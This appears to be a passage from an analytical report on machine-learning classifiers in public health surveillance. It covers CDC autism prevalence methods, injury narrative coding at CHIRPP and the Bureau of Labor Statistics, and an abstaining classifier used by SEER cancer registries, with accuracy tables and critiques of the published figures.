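The program flagged 708 children, 46 fewer than the clinicians counted. This gave a prevalence of 14.6 per 1,000, compared with the published 15.5. The estimate was 5% too low for boys and 11% too low for girls.

The CDC could have corrected most of this shortfall with the Rogan-Gladen formula and the error rates from 2008, when sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity 88.2%. The program flagged 48.83% of the 2010 children, so the corrected share is:

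(0.4883 + 0.882 − 1) / (0.845 + 0.882 − 1) = 0.509

That comes to about 739 children, which removes two-thirds of the gap.

The same correction makes the estimate for girls worse. Working back from the published percentages, about 321 of the 1,450 children were girls. The clinicians counted about 132 of them as autistic and the program about 117. With the overall error rates from 2008, the formula lowers the program's figure to about 109. The program missed about 22% of the autistic girls, compared with 15% of the autistic boys, and wrongly flagged relatively few of the other girls. Correcting the girls' estimate would require error rates measured on girls, and those rates would be imprecise because one site's records include so few girls.

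### Eight algorithms on the same records

Lee and colleagues tried to close the gap between the program and the clinicians with other methods, including neural networks. They used Georgia records from 2006, 2008 and 2010, covering 3,739 children. (One sentence in the article says 3,379, but the number and percentage of cases fit the larger figure.) They divided the records at random ten times, each time using 57% for training, 13% for validation and 30% for testing. The table shows the test results averaged over the ten divisions, with a mean of 549 cases in the test records.

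| Method | Agreement with clinicians | False cases | Missed cases | Cases reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine with naive Bayes features | 87.6% | 58 | 81 | 526 |
| Random forest | 87.1% | 74 | 71 | 552 |
| Neural network that averages word vectors | 86.3% | 78 | 76 | 552 |
| Neural network that adds word vectors | 85.1% | 88 | 80 | 557 |
| Latent semantic analysis | 85.1% | 66 | 102 | 513 |
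| Ordinary support vector machine | 84.0% | 89 | 91 | 547 |
| Naive Bayes | 77.3% | 157 | 97 | 609 |
| Latent Dirichlet allocation | 58.6% | 158 | 306 | 401 |

The neural networks did no better than the random forest. The ordinary support vector machine came closest to the true total, although it misclassified 180 children, 35 more than the random forest did.

Lee and colleagues preferred the random forest or a neural network for a fully automated system, where the total matters most. They thought the support vector machine with naive Bayes features could be useful in a system where clinicians still read records, if its scores were calibrated.

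The evidence for choosing one over the other was fairly weak. That support vector machine missed 81 cases and wrongly flagged 58, a statistically significant difference, but its prevalence estimate did not differ significantly from the true prevalence. If the underestimate had been stable, the CDC could also have corrected for it.

On average, none of the methods matched the agreement between clinicians, although the best two exceeded 89% on several of the ten random divisions of the data. Lee and colleagues thought better algorithms alone would not help much, because the clinicians could see more than the text of the evaluations. They suggested adding facts such as the child's sex and IQ, the number of evaluations and whether these came from a school or a clinic. Because the divisions mixed records from all three years, the experiment did not show how a program trained on old records would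 do on new ones.

### The rule that replaced the review

For the 2018 count, the network adopted a much simpler case definition. Staff count an 8-year-old living in the area as autistic if the child's records contain at least one of the following:

- a written autism diagnosis from a qualified professional
- a special education classification of autism
- a billing code for autism

The child needs to have received only one of these, at any age. Staff no longer copy out descriptions of behaviour, and clinicians no longer assess them. But people still read records. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, Maenner, Shaw and colleagues explain that staff with clinical expertise checked the wording of diagnostic conclusions, and that about 6% of the 2018 cases were found only because someone had read the file.

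Maenner, Graves and colleagues write that machine learning offered only a limited improvement in speed, because abstractors would still have had to copy most of the same text by hand before a program could process it. They add that the network would have had to train and test a program at every site and keep some clinicians. They compared the new rule with the old review on records from 2014 and 2016.

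| | Clinician review | New rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signs that require staff to copy a record | 35 | 3 |
| Children whose records staff have to copy | 18,408 | 8,783 |
| Evaluations copied | 94,989 | 52,719 |
| Reviews by clinicians | 23,027 | 0 |
| Children counted as autistic | 9,153 | 8,783 |
| Prevalence per 1,000, 2014 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Prevalence per 1,000, 2016 | 18.5 | 17.3 |

With the clinicians' decisions as the reference standard, the new rule had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a positive predictive value of 89.3%. Both figures are close to the random forest's 84.0% and 89.4%, although the records came from different years and sites.

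If staff had simply counted every child in the 2010 Georgia records with a documented diagnosis or school classification, they would have found about 638 of the 754 cases and wrongly added about 56 children. They would have agreed with the clinicians on about 88% of the children, slightly more than the random forest did. The random forest found about 49 cases with no such documentation, but it missed about 54 that a person could have found by looking for a diagnosis.

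### The children lost and the children gained

Clinician review and the new rule both counted the same 7,845 children in 2014 and 2016. The clinicians also counted 1,308 children, 14.3% of their total, who had no documented diagnosis, school classification or billing code. The new rule leaves out all of these children but adds 938 whom the clinicians had not counted, so the total falls by only 4%.

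The two methods agreed on 96.2% of children, but this figure includes more than 49,000 children whom neither method counted. Of the 10,091 children counted by at least one method, only 78% were counted by both. (Maenner, Shaw and colleagues give this share as about 86%, but that is the rule's sensitivity.) The comparison also slightly favours the new rule, because the clinicians' most recent criteria already treated a written diagnosis as sufficient unless the clinicians had reason to overrule it.

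The clinicians' decisions were themselves an unreliable standard. Some of the 938 added children may well have been autistic, since about a third had no evaluation that the clinicians could have used. But 173 of them had a written diagnosis and still did not count as cases under the old method. Among the 1,308 children lost, 288 had an evaluation in which an examiner ruled out autism, but the network's clinicians had counted the child as a case without meeting them. An earlier study of 177 children at a single site compared the old method with clinical examinations and estimated its sensitivity at only 60%.

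### Arguments for and against the change

The main argument for the new rule is that it lets the network cover more places and report sooner. In The Transmitter's *Q&A with Matthew Maenner*, he said the savings had allowed the CDC to support more sites and add a follow-up at age 16. According to the article, the new method is twice as fast. The dates of the reports suggest a smaller gain so far, since the 2016 figures appeared in 2020 and the 2022 figures in 2025.

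The rule also works when a full evaluation is unavailable, as was often the case during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the old method, children with few evaluations were harder to count. Maenner said this probably led to an undercount of non-white children, who had less access to evaluations.

The main argument against the change is that the network no longer looks for autistic children whom schools and doctors have missed. If local services are poor at recognizing autism, the reported prevalence will be low, and readers can't tell from the figures alone whether the area has fewer autistic children or just fewer diagnoses. Maenner, Graves and colleagues see an advantage in this because a low figure could prompt a community to improve its services, but that works only if readers understand that the figure measures identified autism. New Jersey had the largest gap between the two methods because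 its clinicians had found the most children without a diagnosis or school classification.

Changes over time are also harder to interpret. Among children whom the clinicians counted, the share who would have met the new rule rose from 64% in 2000 to about 85% in 2016. Even if the true number of autistic children had stayed the same, better identification would have raised the count under the new rule by about a third. Researchers studying earlier trends still use the clinicians' decisions, as *Trends Over Time in the Prevalence of Autism by Adaptive and Intellectual Functioning Levels* (2025) does for 2000 to 2016.

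Relying on existing diagnoses may be unfair to some groups. HealthDay's *Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnoses Increased for Females Since 2020* (2026) reports that in a large health system, women and girls were diagnosed an average of 3.4 years later than men and boys. A count at age 8 misses a girl diagnosed at 12. CBS News' *Trump puts autistic kids in the spotlight and cuts agencies built to protect them* (August 2026) describes a study in which schools were less likely to identify autism in girls, students of colour and low-income pupils. The network's recent figures show higher prevalence among Black and Hispanic children than among white children, so any shortfall in identification is not obvious from the totals.

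The rule may also count children who are not autistic. Of the children counted in 2018, 4.1% (12.5% in California) had an evaluation ruling out autism that was more recent than any confirming it. Another 5.4% of the total had only a billing code as evidence. Some of these children may still be autistic. Maenner, Shaw and colleagues called for studies to estimate how many autistic children are undiagnosed and how many diagnoses are false.

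The new rule seems a reasonable way to measure how many children have been identified and may need services, but it is a weaker way to find out whether autism itself is becoming more common. To answer that question, the network would need clinicians to examine a sample of children, including some with no diagnosis.

### The latest counts, and language models

The first count under the new rule, for 2018, found 23.0 autistic children per 1,000, or one in 44. *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 and 8 Years*, by Shaw, Williams and colleagues, used the same rule at 16 sites and found 32.2 per 1,000 for 2022, or one in 31. Prevalence rose by 22.8% between 2020 and 2022 at the five sites where neither the boundaries nor the data sources had changed, so new sites do not explain the whole increase.

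Prevalence in 2022 ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 at the California site. Differences in who is evaluated could easily explain much of that gap. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has nevertheless cited the network's figures as evidence of an autism epidemic, according to CBS News' *Autism rate rises to 3% of children in CDC study*. Céline Gounder, a physician interviewed for the article, pointed to broader definitions and a more active search for autism, though she also thought there seemed to be an underlying increase.

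In Indiana, the network had only billing codes and school categories, so its staff could not read any evaluations. Seven sites had earlier piloted a low-cost statewide count that links electronic data with no manual review. These two methods, which only match codes, are the closest the network has come to fully automated surveillance.

The methods described for the 2022 count include no language model or other classifier. The 2016 and 2019 experiments cannot show how well a current language model would do on these records. The older programs worked mainly from lists of words and short phrases, so they could easily confuse a child who avoided eye contact with one who did not. Lee and colleagues also doubted that some of the more complex neural networks of the time could handle the longest records, which ran to about 20,800 words. Current language models can process that much text at once and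 take account of word order.

Outside researchers would have trouble testing a language model on these records, because the evaluations are confidential and Lee and colleagues offered to share them only as tables of numbers, without the words. The CDC could test one on the old Georgia records, for which it has the clinicians' decisions. To test one on current records, it would first have to pay clinicians to resume reading them.

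## Injury reports: finding and coding cases in short texts

The autism network could stop interpreting descriptions of behaviour because most of the children it counted already had a diagnosis on file. Injury surveillance depends more on the text, because a diagnosis of a broken wrist doesn't show whether a child fell from a bunk bed or a trampoline, which safety officials need to know. That detail is often in a sentence or two written by a nurse, a parent or an employer.

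Staff first find the records that describe an injury, then assign each one codes for its cause and circumstances. Missing an injury lowers the total, while giving it the wrong cause code leaves the total unchanged but makes one hazard look more common than it is and another less common.

### Finding injuries among emergency visits

The Canadian Hospitals Injury Reporting and Prevention Program (CHIRPP) has collected details of injuries and poisonings from emergency departments since 1990. Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues (2025) note in *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* that CHIRPP data have supported safety rules for cribs, magnetic toys and corded window coverings. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, staff found injury cases by reading the notes from every emergency visit, and the backlog reached about three years.

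In *AI-Driven Injury Reporting in Pediatric Emergency Departments*, Singh, Celik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could do this first reading. Their dataset contained 217,173 hand-labelled visits from October 2018 to January 2023. They used 203,625 to develop the models and kept the most recent 13,548 for testing.

The two best models, DistilBERT and a larger version of BERT, are transformers, which are neural networks that analyze each word in the context of the surrounding words. Both are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so the notes can stay there. They can process only about 500 words or pieces of words at a time, so another program first removed sections such as laboratory results, cutting the median note length from 752 words to 292.

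The researchers set the cutoff to find 90% of the injuries, CHIRPP's standard. Specificity was about 99%. They calculated that staff would have to read only 17% of the records with DistilBERT, or 16% with the larger model.

Of the test visits, 2,175 met CHIRPP's criteria. At the reported error rates, DistilBERT would send the coordinator about 1,960 of these, along with about 160 non-cases, and discard the other 218 or so. The coordinator would therefore spend most of the remaining time confirming correct decisions, while most of the errors would be among the roughly 11,400 discarded records, which nobody would read.

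Singh and colleagues report a single sensitivity for all injuries, so it isn't clear whether the missed tenth mostly involves one hazard, such as a particular kind of poisoning. They warn that the models will need retraining as products such as hoverboards and e-bikes cause new kinds of injury.

The amount of reading saved also depends on the share of visits that are for injuries. Injuries accounted for 24.8% of visits in the development data and 16% in the test data. At the higher share, the same error rates would leave about 23% of records to read.

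A larger problem is that the article's estimate of the annual saving conflicts with its own case count. The estimate is based on 77,677 visits in 2019, at 20 seconds each. It has the classifier sparing staff 64,472 records, or 358 hours, which leaves only 13,205 records to pass on. But the article also gives 37,037 of those visits as CHIRPP cases, and finding 90% of them would mean passing on more than 33,000 records. With that many cases, the saving would be closer to 243 hours. The case count may itself be wrong, since the whole dataset, covering more than four years, contains only 52,663 cases.

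Testing on the latest visits was sensible because a classifier in use always handles records newer than its training data. But the researchers tested the models on stored records from one hospital, so they did not measure errors in live use or at other hospitals, where doctors may write their notes differently.

### Coding a cause when the models agree

Helen Marucci-Wellman, Mark Lehto and Helen Corns used models to assign each narrative in a set of workers' compensation claims to a broad category of event, such as exposure to noise. People coded the narratives on which the models disagreed or made weak predictions.

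Some of these models used naive Bayes, which learns how often each word appears in past narratives with a given code. It multiplies the probabilities for the words in a new narrative, as if they occurred independently, and weights the result by how common the code is. The assumption is false ("fell" and "ladder" often occur together), but the method is quick and often works.

In *A combined Fuzzy and Naïve Bayesian strategy can be used to assign event codes*, a Fuzzy Bayesian model and a Naïve Bayesian model coded the claims on which they agreed. *A practical tool for public health surveillance* (2015) used both agreement and prediction strength to sort 15,000 narratives and left 4,853 for people to review. In *Classifying injury narratives of large administrative databases for surveillance*, Marucci-Wellman, Corns and Lehto (2017) compared two ways of choosing narratives for human review.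 One selected the 30% on which a logistic regression model was least confident, and the other selected every narrative on which three models disagreed.

The accuracy figures combine the machine's codes with the human ones. If the human codes all count as correct, the accuracy of the machine's share is:

(combined accuracy − share coded by people) / (1 − share coded by people)

| How narratives were chosen for people | Share coded by people | Combined accuracy | Implied accuracy of the machine's codes |
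|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two models disagree | 36% | 90% | 84% |
| Two models, with people coding half | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Two models disagree or are unsure | 32% | 87% | 81% |
| Logistic regression is least confident | 30% | 89% | 84% |
| Three models do not all agree | 41% | 93% | 88% |

In the 2015 study, about one in five of the codes that nobody checked was wrong, although the combined accuracy was 87%. A health department needs the figure in the last column to judge how far it can trust the unchecked codes.

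Compared with using one model's confidence, requiring three models to agree meant that people coded 11 more narratives in every 100, and the final data contained four fewer errors per 100. Marucci-Wellman and colleagues recommended logistic regression alone where staff time is short. They had more confidence in agreement between models that make predictions in fundamentally different ways.

### Automatic coding at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

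The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used automatic coding in its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses for more than a decade. The survey collects about 300,000 descriptions a year from employers' injury logs. Each can need six codes: the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source and sometimes a secondary source. If a nurse strains her back catching a patient who slips, the event is "overexertion in catching" and the source is the patient.

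In *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*, the Bureau's Alexander Measure (2014) estimated that initial coding took 25,000 hours a year, or about five minutes per case. Measure trained programs to do this work using cases that staff had already coded. Simple rules would not have saved much time, since more than 80% of the 10,325 cases coded as janitors and cleaners in the 2011 survey had job titles containing neither "janitor" nor "cleaner".

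The Bureau began using the method for the 2014 survey, starting with occupation codes, and then extended it to the other codes. The program calculates a probability for every possible code and assigns the most likely one only if its probability exceeds a threshold.

| Code | Assigned automatically, 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Occupation | 26% | 60% | 75% |
| Nature of injury | 0% | 57% | 70% |
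| Part of body | 0% | 42% | 68% |
| Source | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Event | 0% | 0% | 14% |

By 2019 the program assigned about 85% of all codes, including those for secondary sources. The share fell in 2020 because people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona". It reached about 92% for 2021 and 2022, after the Bureau added COVID-19 cases to the training data and switched to a transformer.

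The first comparison between the programs and human coders was fairly weak. Measure hid the original codes of 1,000 cases, asked trained coders to recode the cases, and scored both the coders and the programs against the original codes. This method may have favoured programs trained on the Bureau's past decisions.

In *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, Measure (2017) used a better reference standard. Three experts from different regions independently coded each of 1,000 cases, and experts in the national office settled the disagreements. This let him score both the Bureau's original manual process, including its usual checks, and a new neural network.

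| Code | Accuracy, manual process | Accuracy, neural network | Macro-F1, manual process | Macro-F1, neural network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% | 46.4 | 56.0 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% | 38.2 | 54.0 |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% | 62.0 | 73.4 |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% | 32.2 | 44.4 |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% | 40.7 | 52.4 |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% | 18.2 | 26.2 |

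The network made an average of 39% fewer errors than the manual process, even though it had to code every case, including those normally left to people. Much of the difference was in the more detailed codes. For broad groups of events, the manual process was right 82.1% of the time and the network 86.7%.

This is unusually good evidence that a program can code more accurately than the people it replaces. But the test cases came from 2011 and the training data from 2011 to 2015, so the experiment did not show how the network would handle later changes in work or language. Some cases also had no clear answer. A "firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two occupation codes, and the experts agreed with each other only 70.4% of the time on average.

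People still assign codes when the program's confidence is too low. These were about 8% of codes in 2021 and 2022, but between 8% and 48% of cases could have had at least one, depending on how often several fell in the same case. People are also needed when the categories change. The Bureau adopted a new injury classification for the 2023 survey and had to convert its old training data. Measure had warned in 2017 that such a change could force a return to manual coding until there were enough examples.

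### Why rare causes suffer most

Suppose 30 of 300,000 injury reports describe workers hit by a new type of warehouse robot. If a program codes all 30 as ordinary collisions with moving objects, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, but the statistics show no injuries from the robots. If these injuries increase tenfold the next year and the program makes the same error, it still loses only 0.1 points.

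A program can easily give a rare injury a common code because it learns how common each code is. Say the training data contain 30,000 ordinary collisions and 30 robot injuries. A naive Bayes program will choose the robot code only if the words in the report are more than 1,000 times as likely in a robot injury as in an ordinary collision. The word "robot" might be enough. But 30 examples are unlikely to include every name workers use for the machine, and if the hazard is completely new, there may be no code for it.

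Macro-F1, the second measure in the table of the Bureau's results, shows this weakness better than accuracy does. For each code, the F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

Macro-F1 averages these scores (here multiplied by 100) across codes, so a code used twice counts as much as one used 2,000 times. The neural network's accuracy on event codes was 69.8%, but its macro-F1 was 44.4. The manual process scored lower, at 32.2, so sending a rare injury to an ordinary coder doesn't guarantee the right code. But a person can notice and report that an injury fits none of the existing codes.

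Mukhi and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a neural network to assign CHIRPP's codes. The network matched human coders on the direct cause of injury, which has 861 possible codes, in 77.9% of cases. Training and testing on seven years of records instead of two raised this only to 79.1%. They thought some codes were so rare that even the larger dataset contained too few examples.

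Common codes also inflated some of the results. The network matched human coders on vehicle type in 98.8% of cases, but in only 84.9% once the researchers removed missing and unknown values. For intent, one or more dominant codes covered over 90% of cases, so the network's accuracy of about 99% doesn't show how well it recognized deliberate injuries.

The researchers suggest training on equal numbers of common and uncommon codes. This should help the program recognize rare causes, but it will also make them seem more likely than they are, so staff would have to recalibrate the scores before using them to choose records for review. *Examination and utilization of rare features in text classification of injury narratives*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, favours adding experts' knowledge of the injury definitions and concludes that more training data alone would not produce the same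 improvement in the linear classifiers it studied.

Human review helps only if the rare cases reach a person. The 2015 compensation study reported consistently high positive predictive values even for small categories such as needle sticks. Narratives coded as needle sticks were therefore usually correct, but the program could still have coded other needle sticks as something else. Marucci-Wellman and colleagues concluded that rare events need more sophisticated filtering or specially tailored methods.

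CHIRPP's software now lets staff review low-confidence cases and check a random sample of the rest. Reviewing low-confidence cases would miss errors that the software made with high confidence, and the random sample would rarely include a very uncommon hazard. In the warehouse example, a random audit of 300 reports would include a robot injury only about 3% of the time. The Bureau's keyword search for COVID-19 avoided both problems, but it was possible only because people already knew about the disease.

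### Language models with few examples

A language model might be able to apply a rare code's written definition without having seen many past cases, but early results were discouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Can Not Yet Reliably Read and Extract Information from Clinical Notes*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study of 54,569 emergency visits in which ChatGPT-4, now an old model, could not reliably determine whether injured cyclists and scooter riders had worn helmets.

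In *AI powered patient records analysis for injury surveillance in children and adolescents*, Feer, Saaro and colleagues (2026) tried a language model in Switzerland, which has no large collection of coded injuries to learn from. They further trained Mistral 7B, a small model released in 2024, on 1,800 medical histories from a children's hospital in Zurich and tested it on 200 others. The model had to find the relevant words and then assign codes at up to three levels of detail.

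Human annotators also had trouble with the task, and kappa was 0.45 in the first test of agreement between them. After the researchers cut the number of codes from 1,187 to 574 and trained new annotators, kappa rose to 0.73. The model's best average F1 was 0.64 for recognizing the type of information, such as the place or mechanism of an injury. It fell to 0.40 for the broadest codes and 0.23 for the most detailed. The 2,000 annotated histories contained only about seven examples of each detailed code in use.

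The researchers also used the model to estimate how common each code was among all 30,876 injuries, correcting for its known errors. The estimates ranked the codes in nearly the same order as the human annotations did, with a correlation of 0.948. But only 3% of injuries were estimated to have happened at home, compared with 13% in the human-coded sample. The estimates also ranked schools and day care above homes as places of injury, while the human annotations ranked homes slightly higher. The sample was random and large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Feer and colleagues concluded that the system was not ready for use.

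Other developers are combining language models with more predictable methods. *AISA* (2026), a system for highway construction, uses the Bureau's injury codes and is designed to classify incidents deterministically rather than rely on language models alone. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 project on mining accidents that combined a hierarchy of codes with conformal prediction, which can keep several possible codes when no single code is clearly right.

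A larger or newer model might do much better than the Swiss one, but researchers would need more coded records to find out. In a test of 200 histories, a cause responsible for 1% of injuries appears only about twice.

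## Cancer registries: a model that declines to code uncertain reports

Cancer registries have a program code the clearest records and leave the rest to people, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. The Bureau's program selects records by comparing a probability with a threshold, whereas the registries' model learned during training which reports to leave to a person.

A cancer registry tries to record every cancer diagnosed in its area. Its staff, called cancer registrars, often first learn of a case from a pathology report, in which a pathologist describes tissue seen under a microscope.

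### What registrars take from a pathology report

Registrars turn the report's text into standard codes for five facts about the tumour.

| Field | What it records | Possible codes | Example |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Site | The organ where the cancer began | 70 | Lung |
| Subsite | The part of that organ | 325 | Upper lobe |
| Histology | The type of tumour, judged from its cells | 599 | Adenocarcinoma |
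| Laterality | The side of the body | 7 | Left |
| Behaviour | Whether the tumour is benign, borderline, confined to where it began, or invasive | 4 | Invasive |

The numbers of codes come from *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025). The site where a cancer began can be hard to identify because the tissue may come from a place the cancer has spread to. If breast cancer has spread to the lung, a report on the lung tissue should still get the code for breast.

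The US National Cancer Institute's Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results (SEER) Program collects data from registries covering about 48% of the population. These registries record more than 850,000 new cases a year, and each finished case draws on about 3.6 records, according to slides by Hanson and Hsu, two leaders of the project that built the model.

The number of reports is growing faster than the number of cancers. According to notes from a users' meeting published by SEER (2025), more laboratories are sending reports, and several registries have begun to accept unfiltered ones, many of which describe no cancer. Laboratories also send updated copies, and 10% to 20% of the manual coding tasks involve two or more reports on the same specimen.

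### How the model reads a report and learns to abstain

The National Cancer Institute built the model with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos have the necessary computers and expertise. The published experiments with abstention used a convolutional neural network, which represents each word as a list of numbers and scans the report three, four or five words at a time. For each of 900 patterns it has learned, the network keeps only the strongest match anywhere in the report. A separate output layer for each field then turns those 900 values into probabilities for that field's codes.

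The 2025 version could process up to 3,000 words of a report. The researchers reversed the word order before cutting off the excess, because the most important information tends to come near the end. The registries themselves use a hierarchical self-attention network, which weighs the words in each short passage against one another and then does the same with the passages. Adding one feature to either kind of network makes it a deep abstaining classifier.

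That feature is one more possible answer for each field, "abstain". No report in the training data has this label. Instead, the researchers changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. For one report and one field, it is:

loss = (1 − a) × (−log c) + α × (−log(1 − a))

Here a is the probability the model assigns to abstaining, and c is the share of the remaining probability it assigns to the correct code. The first term is the usual penalty for a poor answer, which shrinks as a rises. The second term is the penalty for abstaining, which grows without limit as a approaches 1. The setting α determines the size of this second penalty.

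If α is 1 and c is 0.9, the usual penalty is only 0.11 (using natural logarithms), and any abstention increases the loss. If α is 1 and c is 0.1, the penalty is 2.3, and the model can reduce the loss to about 1.8 by raising a to 0.57. Abstaining reduces the loss only when c is below e^−α, which is 0.37 if α is 1 and 0.61 if α is 0.5, so a lower α produces more abstentions.

The correct code is available only during training. The model declines to code a new report if the text resembles reports it tended to code incorrectly.

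SEER required at least 97% accuracy, so the researchers had the training software adjust a separate α for each field until the model was right on 97% to 98% of the reports it coded, with as few abstentions as possible. Staff could in principle instead set α by weighing the harm from errors against the effort of reviews, as with the cutoffs described earlier.

An earlier test raises some doubt about how much the special training adds. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, ran an ordinary version of the network on the reports that the abstaining version had coded. The ordinary version was right about the site 98.75% of the time and the abstaining version 98.80%. Learning to abstain helped identify the confusing reports but did not improve the answers on the others. An ordinary cutoff might have picked out many of the same reports.

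### The price of 97% accuracy

The 2025 experiment used about 1.04 million reports from Louisiana and Kentucky.

| Field | Accuracy if the model codes every report | Accuracy with abstention | Share of reports coded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour | 98.0% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Site | 91.8% | 97.6% | 82.5% |
| Laterality | 91.7% | 97.6% | 78.5% |
| Subsite | 68.7% | 97.5% | 28.0% |
| Histology | 78.6% | 97.5% | 21.5% |
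| All five together | 52.2% | 97.5% | 12.7% |

The model could code behaviour on almost every report, but histology on only 21.5%. One uncertain field is enough to send a report to a registrar, so the share with all five fields coded can't be higher than 21.5%. It would be that high only if every report with a clear histology were also clear in the other four fields. If abstentions in the five fields were unrelated, it would be about 4%. The actual share is 12.7% because a report that is unclear in one field is often, but not always, unclear in others.

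A lower accuracy target would let the model code many more reports. The 2020 version had a target of 95%, but limiting abstentions to half of the reports took priority. It coded histology for 61% of reports, with 90% accuracy. Its coverage was nearly three times that of the later version and its error rate about four times as high, although the two experiments used different reports and slightly different codes.

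Some abstentions occur because the report lacks information that the model needs, and a better model couldn't find it there either. For example, under SEER's rules for lung cancer, a registrar may code "non-small cell carcinoma, consistent with adenocarcinoma" as adenocarcinoma only if a physician has confirmed it or the patient has received treatment for it. Otherwise, the correct code is the vaguer "non-small cell carcinoma". Evidence of confirmation or treatment is in the patient's other records, which the registrar can consult and the model can't. For this reason, *CAT*, a paper on triage of the same kind of report, describes it as implausible that a program could match the experts' error rate on all reports.

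The training labels have a related flaw. Every report about a tumour gets the tumour's final codes, even if the report doesn't mention the facts behind them. A model's output can therefore be correct for the report's text and still be counted as wrong.

### What happens to the rarer types

A model that is 97% accurate across all the reports it codes can still be much less accurate on rare types. The table divides the reports on some lung and breast cancers into those the 2025 model left for people to code, those it coded correctly, and the rest, which it must have coded wrongly.

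| Correct histology | Reports | Left to people | Coded correctly | Coded wrongly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lung, small cell carcinoma | 17,255 | 58.7% | 41.2% | 0.1% |
| Lung, adenocarcinoma | 54,821 | 87.8% | 12.1% | 0.1% |
| Breast, ductal carcinoma | 193,345 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Breast, lobular carcinoma | 20,596 | 85.7% | 13.7% | 0.6% |
| Breast, mixed ductal and lobular | 9,258 | 94.1% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
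| Breast, all types outside the top four | 26,425 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The model never used the code for mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma. It left most reports of that type to people, as it should have, but gave about 550 of them the wrong code. In one example from Dhaubhadel and colleagues, it coded the report as plain ductal carcinoma. For breast cancer types outside the top four, it was right on only about one in 24 of the reports it coded.

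So abstention greatly reduces the problem seen with rare injury causes but doesn't remove it. If nobody corrected these errors later, the count of ductal carcinomas would hardly change, but mixed carcinomas would lose almost 6% of their reports. A registry that publishes figures on rare types needs to know the error rate for each type, or to send every report that might describe one to a registrar.

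### In use at the registries

Georgia, Utah and Louisiana began using the model between May and August 2021. By February 2023, SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023) listed 16 registries using it, and Hanson and Hsu later reported 19, covering about 39% of the US population.

SEER's manual *Screening for Reportability* (2025) describes two automatic steps in the current workflow. A separate model first decides whether a report concerns a cancer that the registry must record. If the model finds no such cancer, the software uses the report only to update information about known patients, and no registrar has to read it.

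The abstaining model then tries to code the remaining reports. If it is confident about a report as a whole, the software accepts its codes. Other reports fall short of that standard, but the model is confident about site, histology, behaviour and laterality separately. The software accepts most of these too and sends a random sample (10% in 2023) to registrars as a check.

The software does not need a subsite to code a report. If the model can identify that a cancer began in the lung but not where in the lung, the software can record "lung, unspecified". This helps explain why the registries code more than the experiment's 12.7% of reports automatically, although they also use a different network. However, these records omit detail that a registrar might have found in the text.

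The random sample is sensible, but the published workflow draws it only from the second group. Reports in the most confident group and those rejected as containing no reportable cancer need their own audits, for the same reasons as the high and low bands in the earlier example.

Hanson and Hsu report that the model codes 23% to 27% of pathology reports, with more than 98% accuracy across all fields. They also say it saves about 14,000 hours a year but do not explain how they calculated this. For The Record, a trade magazine, reported in 2023 that the 12 registries then using the model reviewed over four million reports a year. If the model codes a quarter of four million reports, and each would have taken a person 50 seconds, it saves about 14,000 hours. The figure is plausible, but it looks more like an estimate than a measurement of staff time. The team hoped to code 50% of reports by the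 end of 2024.

### Moving a model to another registry

Pathologists in different places write differently, so a model may do worse on reports from a registry that supplied none of its training data. In the 2020 experiment, Dhaubhadel and colleagues trained the abstaining model on reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, then tested it on other reports from those two states and on reports from Utah and New Jersey.

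| Field | Left to people, Louisiana and Kentucky | Left to people, Utah and New Jersey | Errors in coded reports, Louisiana and Kentucky | Errors in coded reports, Utah and New Jersey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Site | 24.5% | 28.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Laterality | 43.9% | 48.2% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Histology | 38.8% | 47.4% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Subsite | 20.4% | 21.7% | 26.3% | 28.6% |

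The model abstained more often in the new states on every field except behaviour, as a registry would want. But the errors among the reports it did code also increased, by more than half for site. Dhaubhadel and colleagues concluded that the model generalizes well. That is fair for most fields, but a model that reaches its target accuracy in one registry may not reach it in the next.

The model that decides whether a report describes a reportable cancer performed less well. Its developers trained it on about 3.8 million reports from Seattle, where it was more than 99% accurate, even on reports from later years. After Kentucky began using it in November 2023, it sent registrars many reports with no reportable cancer.

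Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, trained the same kind of network on Kentucky's own reports and compared the two networks on 418,166 other reports.

| | Trained in Seattle | Trained in Kentucky |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reportable reports missed | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Non-reportable reports sent to registrars | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| Total sent to registrars, approximately | 201,000 | 180,000 |

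The Kentucky model cut false alarms almost in half, but the number of reports registrars would have to read fell by only about 11%, because most of the flagged reports were reportable.

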